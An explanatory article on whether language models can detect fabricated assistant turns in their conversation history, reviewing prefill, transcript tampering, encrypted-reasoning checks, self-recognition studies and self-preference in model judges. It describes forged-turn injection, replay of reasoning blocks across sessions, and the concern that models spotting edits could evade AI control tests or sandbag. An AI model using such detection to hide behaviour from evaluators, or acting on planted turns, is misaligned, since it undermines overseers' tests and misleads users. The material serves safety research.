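# Can a Language Model Authenticate Its Own Past Turns by Recognizing Its Own Text?

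## What it would mean for a model to authenticate its own past turns

A large language model is a program that continues text. In a chat product such as ChatGPT or Claude, that text is a transcript of messages between a person and the model, in the order they were supposedly sent. The transcript is usually the model's only evidence of what it wrote earlier. Someone else stores the transcript between messages and can edit it, so it can contain messages under the model's name that the model never wrote.

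Authenticating a message means establishing that it came from its supposed source, which engineers normally do with cryptographic keys. Language models can, to some degree, tell text they generated from text by other models or by people. Researchers have studied this ability, which they call self-recognition, since 2024, and it might do part of the job of authentication without keys. The term does not imply that a model has a self.

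### How a model gets its past back

A model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change while people chat with it, so they hold no record of what it writes. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, the interface is stateless by default. The developer's program keeps a copy of the conversation, adds each new reply to it, and sends the whole conversation with every request. When the model writes its tenth reply, it reads the nine earlier replies as input, just as it reads the user's words.

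A label separates the two. Each message has a field for its role, such as "user" or "assistant", and a message with the assistant role is an assistant turn. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, defines the role as the source of a message and describes "assistant" as "sampled from the language model". But OpenAI also explains that the application always sets the role from outside, and that developers may send assistant messages the assistant never generated, so the label records what the caller claims. Before the model runs, software turns the list of messages into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a marker at the start of each turn that gives its role. These markers are the only explicit information about authorship the model gets.

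When a request to Claude contains two assistant messages in a row, Anthropic combines them into a single turn. If a caller adds a fabricated message directly after a genuine one, no turn boundary separates the two.

### A transcript with a fabricated turn

OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, contains the smallest example of a fabricated turn, meaning an assistant turn, or part of one, that the model did not generate in that conversation. A program sends three messages at once: "knock knock." from the user, "Who's there?" from the assistant, and "Orange." from the user. Whoever wrote the guide typed the assistant's message. This fabrication is harmless, but it is about as hard to detect as any could be, because almost any chat model would have replied with the same words, so the text alone cannot reveal it.

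In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) built transcripts of the same shape, but with a less natural assistant turn in the middle. In one, the user asks the model to choose between indie games and blockbuster games. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, picks indie games when it answers for itself. The researchers inserted an assistant turn that picks blockbusters and gives reasons, followed by a user message that asks for one final answer. The model then has to answer as the apparent author of an opinion it would not have given. It can't identify the inserted turn from the format, because the turn has the same role marker and position as a real one.

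In a deployed product, more people could have written or altered the model's past turns. A developer may write assistant turns to show the model a good answer or to steer it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the character and conduct the company intends for Claude, warns that operators, the businesses that build on the model, "could inject text into the conversation". A user can do the same by editing earlier replies, if the product allows it, or by calling the model directly. An intruder who can write to the database where an application stores its conversations can change the model's turns, and the application will send the altered version with the next request.

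Suppose the altered turn reads, "I have checked this customer's identity and approved the refund." OpenAI's rules give assistant messages no authority, so a command planted there should not bind the model. But this sentence is a false report of completed work, and it can cause harm even though it contains no command.

Researchers insert turns for good reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put an out-of-place word ("bread") into a Claude model's reply and then asked the model about it, to test whether a model can tell its intended outputs from accidental ones. Safety evaluators write a series of harmful actions into the assistant's turns to see whether the model continues them. Editing or replacing a model's outputs is also a basic tool in AI control, a family of methods for getting safe work out of a model that might be untrustworthy. Wang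 and colleagues worry that a model able to spot such edits could hide bad behavior during a test, or learn something about the controls around it. It is hard to see how a model could have the ability to detect an intruder's edits without also being able to interfere with these tests and controls.

### What providers still accept in late 2026

This kind of insertion is usually called prefill, meaning text that someone else places in the assistant's turn and that the model then continues or builds on. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for a final assistant message in the request, which Claude continues. Wang and colleagues use the broader sense. They inserted private reasoning that stops mid-sentence, the first 25 or so words of an answer, or a complete earlier turn.

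Anthropic is phasing out prefill in the narrow sense. In 2025 its online guide *Prefill Claude’s response* recommended prefill as a "powerful technique" for skipping preambles, fixing an output format and keeping Claude in character. As of late 2026, only Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept a prefill, and newer models return an error if a request ends with one. Anthropic has already retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms and deprecated Claude Opus 4.5.

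That stops callers from filling the last position in the transcript, but they can still fill the earlier ones. In the same guide, Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and gives an example request to Claude Opus 5.5, which doesn't accept prefills. OpenAI also still lets callers supply the history themselves. Other suppliers vary, but Wang and colleagues found 22 models that allowed their insertions on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

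Both companies can also store the conversation themselves. OpenAI can keep it under a permanent identifier or chain each response to the one before, and it saves responses for 30 days by default. Anthropic has a similar feature in trial, with records that expire five minutes after the last request. A record on the provider's server is harder for a caller to alter. Developers don't have to use it, though, and the model works from a transcript either way, so OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens in a chain as new input.

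### What authentication asks for

Authenticating an assistant turn means establishing that this model wrote the text, that nobody has altered it since, and that it is still where the model put it, in the right conversation and the right order. People tend to forget the last condition. Suppose a user asks whether to delete some temporary files and the model replies, "Yes, delete them." If someone moves that reply, unchanged, below a question about customer records, the transcript is a forgery even though the model wrote those words.

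The standard cryptographic tools for authenticating text are message authentication codes and digital signatures. A message authentication code is a short tag that a program computes from a text and a secret key. Anyone with the key can check the text by recomputing the tag and comparing. Changing a single letter gives a different tag, and someone without the key has no practical way to make a valid one. A digital signature works similarly, but uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking. If the program includes a conversation identifier and a turn number in the text it tags, the check also covers which conversation the turn belongs to and its position there.

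Providers already do a good part of this for one kind of text. Many current models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and because the caller carries the transcript, that reasoning passes through the caller. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a cryptographic token on each block of reasoning, which the company's servers verify when the block comes back. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a blog post with an update from August 2026, reports a cryptographer's attempts to get around such checks at Anthropic and OpenAI. Any change to a protected block produced an error, but an unchanged block from a different session was accepted, even from a different customer's account. The check therefore covered source and integrity but not place, which is the gap in the example of the deleted files. Missing blocks can pass as well, since AWS's *Thinking encryption*, on the use of Claude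 through Amazon's cloud, allows callers to drop old reasoning except when the model is using tools. The visible text of an assistant turn has no comparable protection, and providers even invite callers to write such turns themselves. The server does all the checking described here, without involving the model.

Without a key, authentication has to rely on the text itself. Either the model says whether it wrote a given turn, or a program computes an answer from the model's probabilities. Similarly, a bank clerk might identify a customer by handwriting instead of a PIN. The idea has some promise because the model reading the turn is the same program that would have written it, and it can calculate how likely it was to produce each word. But this only estimates whether the model *would* have written the text, while authentication requires knowing whether it *did*. The answers differ for "Who's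 there?", and how much they differ elsewhere depends on which of several kinds of forgery is involved.

### Measuring text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software picks one, usually with some randomness. The model also assigns these probabilities when it reads existing text, and most of the statistics in this field are computed from them.

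The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it before reading it. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which multiplies all these figures by about 0.69 and changes nothing else.)

Entropy is the average surprise of the next token, given the model's predicted probabilities. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each candidate token and the sum runs over all candidates. If four tokens are possible with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits. If the model gives one token a probability of 99% and a single rival the other 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. High entropy means the model is uncertain, so a surprising token there is weak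 evidence of anything, while the same token stands out where entropy is low.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token in a passage. If three tokens have surprises of 1, 2 and 3 bits, the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely options at every step.

Text is on-policy if it was sampled from the model in the given context, and off-policy otherwise. When a caller returns a 100-token reply unchanged, all 100 tokens are on-policy. If the caller replaces the 40th token, that token is off-policy, and so, strictly, are the 60 after it, because they were sampled in a context that included the original token. For on-policy text, if software draws tokens with exactly the probabilities the model gives, the average surprise over a long passage settles close to the average entropy.

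### Measuring a detector

Suppose a model is tested on 100 fabricated turns and 100 genuine ones, and it flags 30 of the fabricated turns and 2 of the genuine ones as fabricated. Its true positive rate, the share of fabricated turns it catches, is 30%. Its false positive rate, the share of genuine turns it wrongly flags, is 2%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on genuine turns and its accuracy on fabricated ones. This model is right about 98% of the genuine turns and 30% of the fabricated ones, so its balanced accuracy is 64%. Chance is 50%, and a model that claims every turn as its own also scores 50%. Ordinary accuracy is misleading when fabrications are rare. In a collection of 1,000 turns with only 10 fabrications, a model that claims every turn would be right 99% of the time without detecting any of the fabrications.

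Small false positive rates matter in the same collection. At the rates above, the detector would catch 3 of the 10 fabrications and raise about 20 false alarms over the 990 genuine turns, so roughly one alarm in eight would be correct.

Some detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, and the user picks a threshold above which a turn counts as fabricated. A lower threshold catches more fabrications but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fabricated turn scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. If two fabricated turns score 0.9 and 0.4 and two genuine turns score 0.6 and 0.1, the fabricated turn scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.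 Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still miss most fabrications when the threshold is strict enough to keep false alarms rare.

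## Tests of whether models recognize their own text

Researchers usually test self-recognition by collecting answers to the same request from several models, and sometimes from people, then showing some of the answers to one of the models and asking which it wrote. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of cognitive abilities in language models, calls this task "amnesic authorship attribution" because the model can't remember writing the answers and must go by patterns in the text.

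Results since 2024 conflict. In one study, GPT-4 picked out its own summaries almost three-quarters of the time. In another, most of ten newer models rarely labeled any text as their own, and all ten performed close to chance when they had to name the author. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of the test on up to 21 models in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, and they attribute much of the conflict to how researchers ask the question.

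In a pairwise test, the model sees two texts and picks the one it wrote. In an individual test, it sees one text and says whether it wrote it. Researchers can place the text in a user's message, as outside material, or in an assistant turn, as if the model had written it earlier in the conversation. St. Amand and colleagues call these the user-tag and assistant-tag formats. A model checking its own past turns is in the same situation as in an individual test with the assistant-tag format, but the four main studies before St. Amand and colleagues' all used the user-tag format.

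### Choosing between two texts

The GPT-4 result comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They suspected that models grade their own text more favorably because they recognize it, so they first had to measure recognition. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, summarize news articles that came with human summaries. Summaries of articles from the XSUM collection were one sentence of up to 30 words, and those of articles from CNN/DailyMail were three or four highlights of fewer than 20 words each. The researchers standardized punctuation and capitalization and cut introductory phrases so that formatting would not reveal the author.

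The researchers then gave each model an article with two summaries, one its own, and a message from someone who had supposedly mixed up their records and needed to know which summary the model wrote. The model could answer only "1" or "2". Its confidence was the probability it gave its own summary's number, divided by the total probability it gave both numbers. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for its own summary and 0.2 for the other would give a confidence of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Because models often favor whichever option comes first or last, the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the two scores.

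The paper's headline accuracy for GPT-4 is 73.5%. The detailed results are a little lower, with an average confidence of 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5 scored 0.54 and 0.48, and Llama 2 stayed within 0.02 of 0.5 on both. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the stronger GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 struggled to tell its own from GPT-4's. GPT-4 was no better at rejecting Llama 2's summaries than GPT-3.5's, which surprised the researchers, who expected a less similar writer to be easier to spot.

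Many of these choices depended on the order of the summaries. When the two summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its answer in 31% of the XSUM pairs and 38% of the CNN/DailyMail pairs. Llama 2 reversed every answer on CNN/DailyMail, so it was choosing by position and ignoring the text. In the pairs where GPT-4 kept its answer, it was right 78% of the time on XSUM and 96% on CNN/DailyMail. These results may not carry over to other kinds of text. Panickssery and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Hoelscher-Obermaier and others that used ten-sentence fables, where GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 and GPT-4 was right less than half the time.

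Laine and colleagues compared machine text only with human text in the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 collection of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. A model continued a passage and then had to distinguish its continuation from a human one. Several models beat chance, but Lindsey describes the results as mixed across models. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), a study of how to strengthen self-recognition, adds that success depended on the prompt. *AwarenessBench* is similar. The model continues a 128-character opening and is then given two "entities", itself and the human author, and has to say which one it is.

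A model could pass a test of this kind by distinguishing machine writing from human writing, without being able to identify which machine wrote the text. That ability would help against an intruder who types a fabricated turn by hand, but not against one who has another chatbot write it.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, tested ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3, using only model-written text. They based the test on security questions, like those a bank might use to check a customer's identity. They asked each model to write questions whose answers would let it tell a copy of itself from a different model. All ten models then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and software removed any answer that named a model or a company. Each model then saw a question with two, three or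 five answers, always including its own, and had to pick the one it wrote. Each model made more than 45,000 such choices.

Guessing succeeds half the time with two answers but only a fifth of the time with five, so the researchers needed a common scale. They assumed that a model scores each answer and picks the highest, and that the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for other models' answers and around X for its own. X measures how strongly the model recognizes its own text. With two answers, the expected accuracy is Φ(X/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% if X is 0, 76% if X is 1, and less than 50% if X is negative. The researchers calculated X from the accuracy with five answers, then used the formula to find the equivalent accuracy with two. For many models the converted figures agreed closely, which suggests that the scale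 is reasonable.

Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition in any of the ten models. Roughly half scored above 50%, and some of the others scored well below that. Accuracy varied a lot between questions. Some models scored above 90% on certain questions, but no more than five of the ten scored above 70% on any one question. Models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

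High accuracy often coincided with obvious habits. Llama 3 70B tends to open by complimenting the user or saying how exciting the question is, and Claude 3 Opus often begins with a mild refusal ("As an AI system, I cannot help with that") before answering anyway. With answers limited to 100 words, Claude 3 Opus recognized its own answers 82% of the time if they had such an opening and 62% if they had neither an opening nor a refusal. For Llama 3 70B, accuracy was 88% on answers with a refusal and 67% on plain ones. Both models therefore had other cues besides these habits. But a forger who has read a few of a model's replies can easily copy its openings, so accuracy that depends on them offers little protection.

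### Claiming the better text

When GPT-3.5 had to choose between its own answer and one by Claude 3 Opus, it picked its own only about 30% of the time. A model that can't tell two texts apart would be right half the time, so GPT-3.5 could evidently tell them apart but usually picked the wrong one. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues explain both figures by suggesting that the model picks the answer that seems best and identifies it as its own. St. Amand and colleagues call this the quality heuristic.

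For example, one security question was how many times the letter "e" occurs in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The correct answer is three, and of the ten answers that Davidson and colleagues print, only GPT-4's is correct. The others range from four to eight. A model that counts the letters correctly when it sees all ten answers, and assumes that the correct answer is its own, will choose GPT-4's.

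The ten models roughly agreed on which models' answers to claim as their own, and the resulting ranking resembled public rankings of model ability, except for GPT-4. The overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers instead asked which answer each model preferred, without mentioning authorship. They then hid the questions and paired answers to different questions, which makes it hard to judge which answer is better. The common ranking became much weaker, and many models moved toward 50%. A writing style should still be visible in an answer to a different question, so this is some evidence that most of the models were not using style.

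Davidson and colleagues suggest that training causes the habit. Developers train chat models by rewarding the replies that people prefer, so a model may come to treat any reply that would earn a high reward as one it would have written. If different companies' human raters have similar tastes, their models will also agree on which replies to claim. The researchers present this as a conjecture and did not test it.

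The rule would also account for much of what Panickssery and colleagues saw. GPT-4 was the strongest of their three models, so a habit of claiming the better summary would make it look like the best at recognition, and the weaker models would fail exactly where they did, against stronger ones. (Llama 2 ended up near 50% and not below it, probably because it mostly went by position.)

St. Amand and colleagues measured the effect on a larger scale. They gave 250 requests to every model in their set. The requests included summaries of how-to articles, general chat, programming tasks and safety-related questions, such as how to fake a bank statement for a loan. They measured the quality of each model's writing by its score on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between pairs of answers. Arena uses the Elo scale, on which a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64%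 of the votes between them. None of the models was specially trained for the task in this part of the study, though the researchers also show that such training can help.

They then compared the accuracy of each evaluator, the model doing the recognizing, with its Elo lead over the model that wrote the other text. Accuracy rose with the lead in all four formats. Evaluators were close to perfect against much weaker models and fell below chance against stronger ones. In pairwise tests with the texts in a user's message, a 100-point lead added about 15 percentage points to accuracy. Depending on the format, the lead explained 23% to 34% of the variation (R²) in an evaluator's accuracy within a given kind of task.

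The researchers also asked the models which text was better, using nearly the same wording as the recognition question. In pairwise tests, the more often a model judged its own text to be better, the more often it recognized that text, with an R² between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the kind of task. That correlation alone doesn't show whether models claim texts because they judge them better or judge them better because they recognize them. The Elo result is better evidence for the quality heuristic, because the scores come from human voters who had no stake in which model was being tested.

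A model's average score in such a test therefore depends on the other writers. A model that uses the quality heuristic will seem good at recognizing its own text if the others are mostly weaker, and will score below chance if they are mostly stronger. This is one reason why a single accuracy figure from any of these studies means little without a list of the other writers.

A model that uses the quality heuristic to check a transcript will tend to accept a fabricated turn if a stronger model wrote it, and to reject a genuine turn that contains a mistake. The heuristic may work better for detecting researchers' edits. In AI control, developers typically have a weaker, trusted model write the replacement text, and St. Amand and colleagues warn that the difference in quality might reveal the replacement. So a model that relies on quality could notice many of its developers' edits and still miss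 those of an intruder with access to a better model.

### Judging one text alone

Accuracy generally falls when the model has no second text for comparison. Panickssery and colleagues showed three models one summary at a time and asked them to answer yes or no to whether they had written it. Only GPT-4 could distinguish authors well enough to be useful, and its result needs careful interpretation.

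To compare this test with the pairwise one, the researchers divided the model's confidence that it wrote its own summary by the sum of that confidence and its confidence that it wrote the other author's summary. GPT-4 scored about 0.71 against human summaries on both collections, and between 0.53 and 0.64 against GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Claude 2. But its confidence was below 0.2 for summaries from every source, including its own. A model that gives "yes" a 4% probability for its own text and 2% for someone else's would score 0.67, which suggests decent recognition, even though it would answer "no" to both. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had the opposite bias and claimed to have written nearly every summary.

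GPT-4's probabilities thus contained some information about authorship that was missing from its answers. A program that can read the probabilities could separate the two texts by setting its own threshold, say 3% in this example, but someone who sees only the reply could not.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten more recent models on single texts, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy. Every model then judged texts by all ten, without seeing the requests that had led to them. In one task it said whether it had written the text, and in another it chose the author from a list.

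Nine texts in ten came from other models, so always answering "no" would give 90% accuracy, and no model did better. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, though longer texts might be expected to offer more clues. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed any text, even their own. In its reasoning on one text, GPT-5 wrote that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea", which suggests that caution was part of the reason. GLM 4.5, by contrast, claimed nearly half of all the texts. One model's accuracy on the long texts was only 11.4%, close to the 10% it would get by claiming every text.

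Bai and colleagues conclude that the models consistently fail at self-recognition, but their measures can make a model with modest ability look as if it has none. A model that claimed 60% of its own texts and 30% of everyone else's would have a balanced accuracy of 65%, well above chance, but an ordinary accuracy of 69%, far below the 90% baseline. The researchers also calculated F1, which combines the share of a model's claims that are correct with the share of its own texts that it claims. No model they tested scored above 30%, but the model in this example would score only about 28%. These figures therefore don't rule out some recognition in the models that made a fair number of claims. For the four that almost never claimed a text, the yes-or-no answers are useless for checking a transcript, though their probabilities may contain some information.

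When the models had to name the author, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Only four of the ten named themselves as the author of any long text, and five did so for the short ones. They attributed 97.7% of the long texts to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of them. Their reasoning often linked good writing with these well-known families, so they seem to have used the quality heuristic again, but credited famous models instead of themselves. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained the phrase "not merely", but the text was by Gemini, which used that phrase more than any other model.

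This second task also requires the model to know its own name. When Bai and colleagues asked the models who they were, nine of the ten always gave the right model family, while GLM said it was Claude half the time. But the models had trouble with exact version names, because a model's training data usually ends before its own release. GPT-5 once dismissed "gpt-5" as a name that didn't exist yet. Failing to choose the right name from the list is therefore weaker evidence against self-recognition than a wrong yes or no. It also matters less for a transcript, where the only question is whether the model wrote the turn.

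St. Amand and colleagues avoided the problem of the 90% baseline by using balanced accuracy. They also told the models that half the texts were their own and showed them the original request. Most models still scored fairly close to 50% when they judged a single text in a user's message. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first in the overall pairwise results to eighth, and Qwen 3.0 80B fell from third to twelfth. Claude Opus 4.1 still did well on everything except programming, and GPT 4.1 did well on all four kinds of task.

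A pair gives the model about twice as much text, lets it look for differences between the two authors, and makes relative quality easier to see. The quality heuristic persists in the individual format, since the Elo lead explains a similar share of the variation there. But the model can no longer make the comparison that the high pairwise scores depended on.

### Recognition between equally strong models

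Quality differences account for only part of the accuracy in these tests. To estimate the rest, St. Amand and colleagues fitted the line y = βx + α, where y is accuracy and x is the evaluator's Elo lead. All evaluators in a given format share the same slope β, but each has its own intercept α, which is the predicted accuracy against an equally strong model (x = 0). If an evaluator used only quality, and Elo measured quality perfectly, α would be 50%.

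It was higher for most evaluators. The table gives the averages and three examples. The number of evaluators drops from 23 to 12 for assistant turns because the researchers ran those tests on fewer models.

| Format | Average at equal Elo | Evaluators above 50% | Claude Opus 4.1 | Qwen 3.0 80B | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two texts in a user's message | 59.9% | 21 of 23 | 72.2% | 78.4% | 53.0% |
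| One text in a user's message | 54.0% | 19 of 23 | 61.5% | 51.4% | 60.1% |
| Two texts as assistant turns | 59.8% | 12 of 12 | 79.2% | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| One text as an assistant turn | 51.6% | 8 of 12 | 54.4% | 51.7% | 49.3% |

Some of these values, such as the 79.2% for Claude Opus 4.1, are far too high to be chance, but they may not reflect recognition of authorship alone. An Arena score sums up a model's quality over all kinds of requests, and two models with the same score can differ a lot in, say, programming. St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for the length or correctness of the answers. Length could matter a good deal, because in Ackerman and Panickssery's earlier study of a small Llama 3 model, accuracy fell once the texts had similar lengths. The published margins of error are probably also too narrow, because the same models supplied the comparison texts for every evaluator.

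As a more direct check, the researchers kept only pairs of models within 20 Elo points of each other. Some evaluators still beat chance, but few pairs remained, and many of those were models from the same company, whose similar training might make recognition harder or easier for reasons unrelated to quality. St. Amand and colleagues treat this check as preliminary. Overall, some models can probably recognize their own writing to some degree, especially when they have another text to compare it with.

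### One turn in the assistant's role

Of these tests, the one in the bottom row of the table comes closest to checking a conversation history. The model receives a user's request followed by a reply in an ordinary assistant turn. In the next message, the user says there is a 50% chance that someone has replaced the reply with another model's text, and asks whether it is the original.

At equal Elo, all twelve evaluators scored within 5 percentage points of chance. Eight scored above chance, by at most 4.4 points, and the average was 51.6%. Given 100 genuine turns and 100 fabricated ones, an evaluator with average accuracy would judge about 103 of the 200 correctly, compared with 100 by guessing. The best evaluator, Claude Opus 4.1, would judge about 109 correctly.

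These values are balanced accuracies, so they determine the gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. At 51.6% the gap is 3.2 points, so a model that caught 30% of the fabricated turns would also flag about 27% of the genuine ones. At the same catch rate, Claude Opus 4.1 would flag about 21% of the genuine turns. The published scores don't show whether a model near 50% was accepting almost everything, rejecting almost everything or answering at random, which would be very different problems in practice.

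A forger can make the task harder by using a better model. In this format, balanced accuracy falls by about 5 points for every 100 Elo points that the forger's model gains on the evaluator. The genuine turns don't depend on the forger, so the whole loss comes from the fabricated ones, and the share of them that the evaluator rejects must fall by about 10 points. Average balanced accuracy is 51.6%, so a forger with a 100-point lead would push the typical evaluator below chance.

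The low scores come mainly from the lack of a second text, not from the assistant label. The same twelve models averaged about 54% at equal Elo on one text in a user's message, only 2 points higher. They averaged almost 60% when they were shown two assistant turns answering the same request and told that exactly one was genuine.

A real transcript has only one answer to each request. A program could get a second by asking the model again, but if the turn in the transcript was genuine, the model would have written both answers, so the question of which one it wrote would have no right answer. The program would have to ask whether the same author wrote both, which is a different test from any of these.

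The experiment also made detection easier in some ways. The model knew that a replacement was likely and only had to look for it, whereas a model in ordinary use has another task to do and usually no reason to suspect a replacement. In other ways, the experiment may have made detection too hard. The models could answer only with a single digit, and each had just one reply to judge, while a long conversation could give a model several genuine replies to compare with a suspicious one. St. Amand and colleagues also caution that their results may not hold for much longer texts or for a model's private reasoning.

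The twelve evaluators are no longer the newest models, and the original providers have stopped hosting several of the models in the wider study. Stronger models generally did better, but much of their advantage seems to come from facing weaker opponents. In pairwise tests with the texts in a user's message, the correlation between a model's Elo score and its accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.80, depending on the kind of task. It dropped to between 0.03 and 0.27 when the researchers kept only opponents within 20 Elo points of the model. A more capable model will therefore not necessarily be much better at recognizing its own text.

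## Self-recognition and self-preference in model evaluators

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of others, because human graders are slow and expensive. The grading model, usually called an evaluator or judge, picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer. The answers it grades sometimes include its own. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above others that people find equally good.

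A model that claims whichever text seems better will also prefer the texts it claims, so the quality heuristic would link recognition to preference. Panickssery and colleagues argued for the opposite direction, in which a judge prefers a text because it recognizes the text as its own. If recognition comes first, a model's claims to have written its past turns could still be reliable, despite the favoritism that recognition causes. If the judgment of quality comes first, those claims partly reflect how good the turn seems.

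### Training judges to recognize their own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues measured self-preference by showing GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 the same pairs of summaries as in their recognition test and asking which summary was better. For any two of the models, the self-preference scores added up to more than 1. The scores of two unbiased judges who agreed about quality would add up to exactly 1. For example, if GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own 40% of the time. So for some pairs of summaries, each model preferred its own.

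To test whether recognition caused self-preference, the researchers altered the models' ability to recognize their own text by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. The examples had the same form as the recognition test, and the model learned to answer with the number of its own summary. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples. Training on one of the two news collections also improved recognition on the other.

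The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models which summary was better. The models that had become better at recognizing their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship between the two scores was close to linear across models. The relationship was less consistent at the level of individual pairs. For GPT-3.5 on XSUM, the rank correlation between its confidence that it wrote a summary and its confidence that the summary was better rose from 0.41 to 0.74 after training on 500 XSUM examples. For Llama 2, it fell from 0.73 to 0.58.

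Fine-tuning can change a model in many ways at once, so Panickssery and colleagues also trained the two models on tasks unrelated to authorship. Three of these concerned the summaries' length, number of vowels and score on a standard readability measure. In two others, the model learned to always answer "1" or to answer at random. All these models showed the same linear relation between self-recognition and self-preference as those trained on recognition, which the researchers took as evidence that the relation was not a by-product of one kind of training.

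The line could also have a less interesting explanation. All of these models learned to answer a question about two summaries with "1" or "2". A model that kept giving the answer it had learned, whatever the question, would get the same score for recognition and preference, and so would fall on the line. This applies equally to models trained on vowel counts and models trained on authorship, so the control tasks don't rule it out.

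The researchers also considered reverse causation, in which fine-tuning made the models write better summaries that were easier to identify and deserved higher ratings. They had judges compare summaries by the fine-tuned models with summaries by the originals, leaving out runs in which the writing had collapsed into strings of "1" and "2". The average preference for the new summaries was 0.46, slightly against them, so better writing can't explain the results. The test doesn't address the quality heuristic, though, because a model could claim whichever existing text it thinks is better even if its own writing hadn't improved.

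In a final experiment without training, the researchers told the judge who had written each summary, sometimes swapping the names. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the label was false. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap made no clear difference, and Llama 2 didn't respond clearly on either dataset.

Panickssery and colleagues concede that this evidence supports their causal claim but doesn't prove it. They had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, so some of the preference may have been deserved. Their claim that models better at recognition show more self-preference also doesn't imply that a model prefers a particular summary *because* it recognizes that summary. To test that, they suggest altering a text so that the model that wrote it no longer recognizes it, then checking whether the preference disappears.

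### Hiding the author

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and three sizes of Llama, answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and explain their choices. The models then judged pairs of these answers. The researchers kept only the pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and only the verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

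An answer key lets researchers distinguish favoritism from deserved praise. As a judge, DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of its comparisons with other models, but according to the key it deserved to win 66%. The three larger models were better judges overall, but their accuracy dropped sharply when their own answer was wrong. Across about 6,700 such comparisons, self-recognition and self-preference had a correlation of 0.63.

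The researchers then had another Llama model, which was not one of the judges, replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Recognition fell, especially among the stronger models, and the judges chose their own wrong answers less often. The new words might have made the answers worse, so the researchers gave the same altered pairs to judges that had written neither answer. Those judges changed their verdicts much less, and human raters who compared 500 originals with their altered versions found them equally good. The researchers saw the same effect when they changed the style of a computer program but not what it did.

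Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. This should have removed the bias if style was the cue, but recognition and self-preference both increased. The researchers' explanation is that the judges, no longer able to go by style, preferred the answer whose content they agreed with and identified it as their own.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped the explanations, attaching the judge's to the rival's choice of option and the rival's to the judge's choice. The three stronger models became more willing to pick the rival's correct option when it came with an explanation they had written, so style still had some influence when it conflicted with belief. The two weaker models showed no such preference for their own writing.

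These results are better evidence about individual texts than the fine-tuning was, because the judge stays the same and only the text changes. But the paraphrasing result also shows that a judge may correctly claim authorship without recognizing its own writing. Models usually agree with themselves, so a judge that picks the answer it agrees with will often be right.

### Favoritism or a hard question

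Strong models tend to write better answers, so a strong model that judges fairly should prefer its own. Researchers therefore compare a judge's verdicts with an answer key or with other models' verdicts. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), for example, used three models that were not under test as the reference and found that the remaining bias depended on the style of the answers and on the judge's later training.

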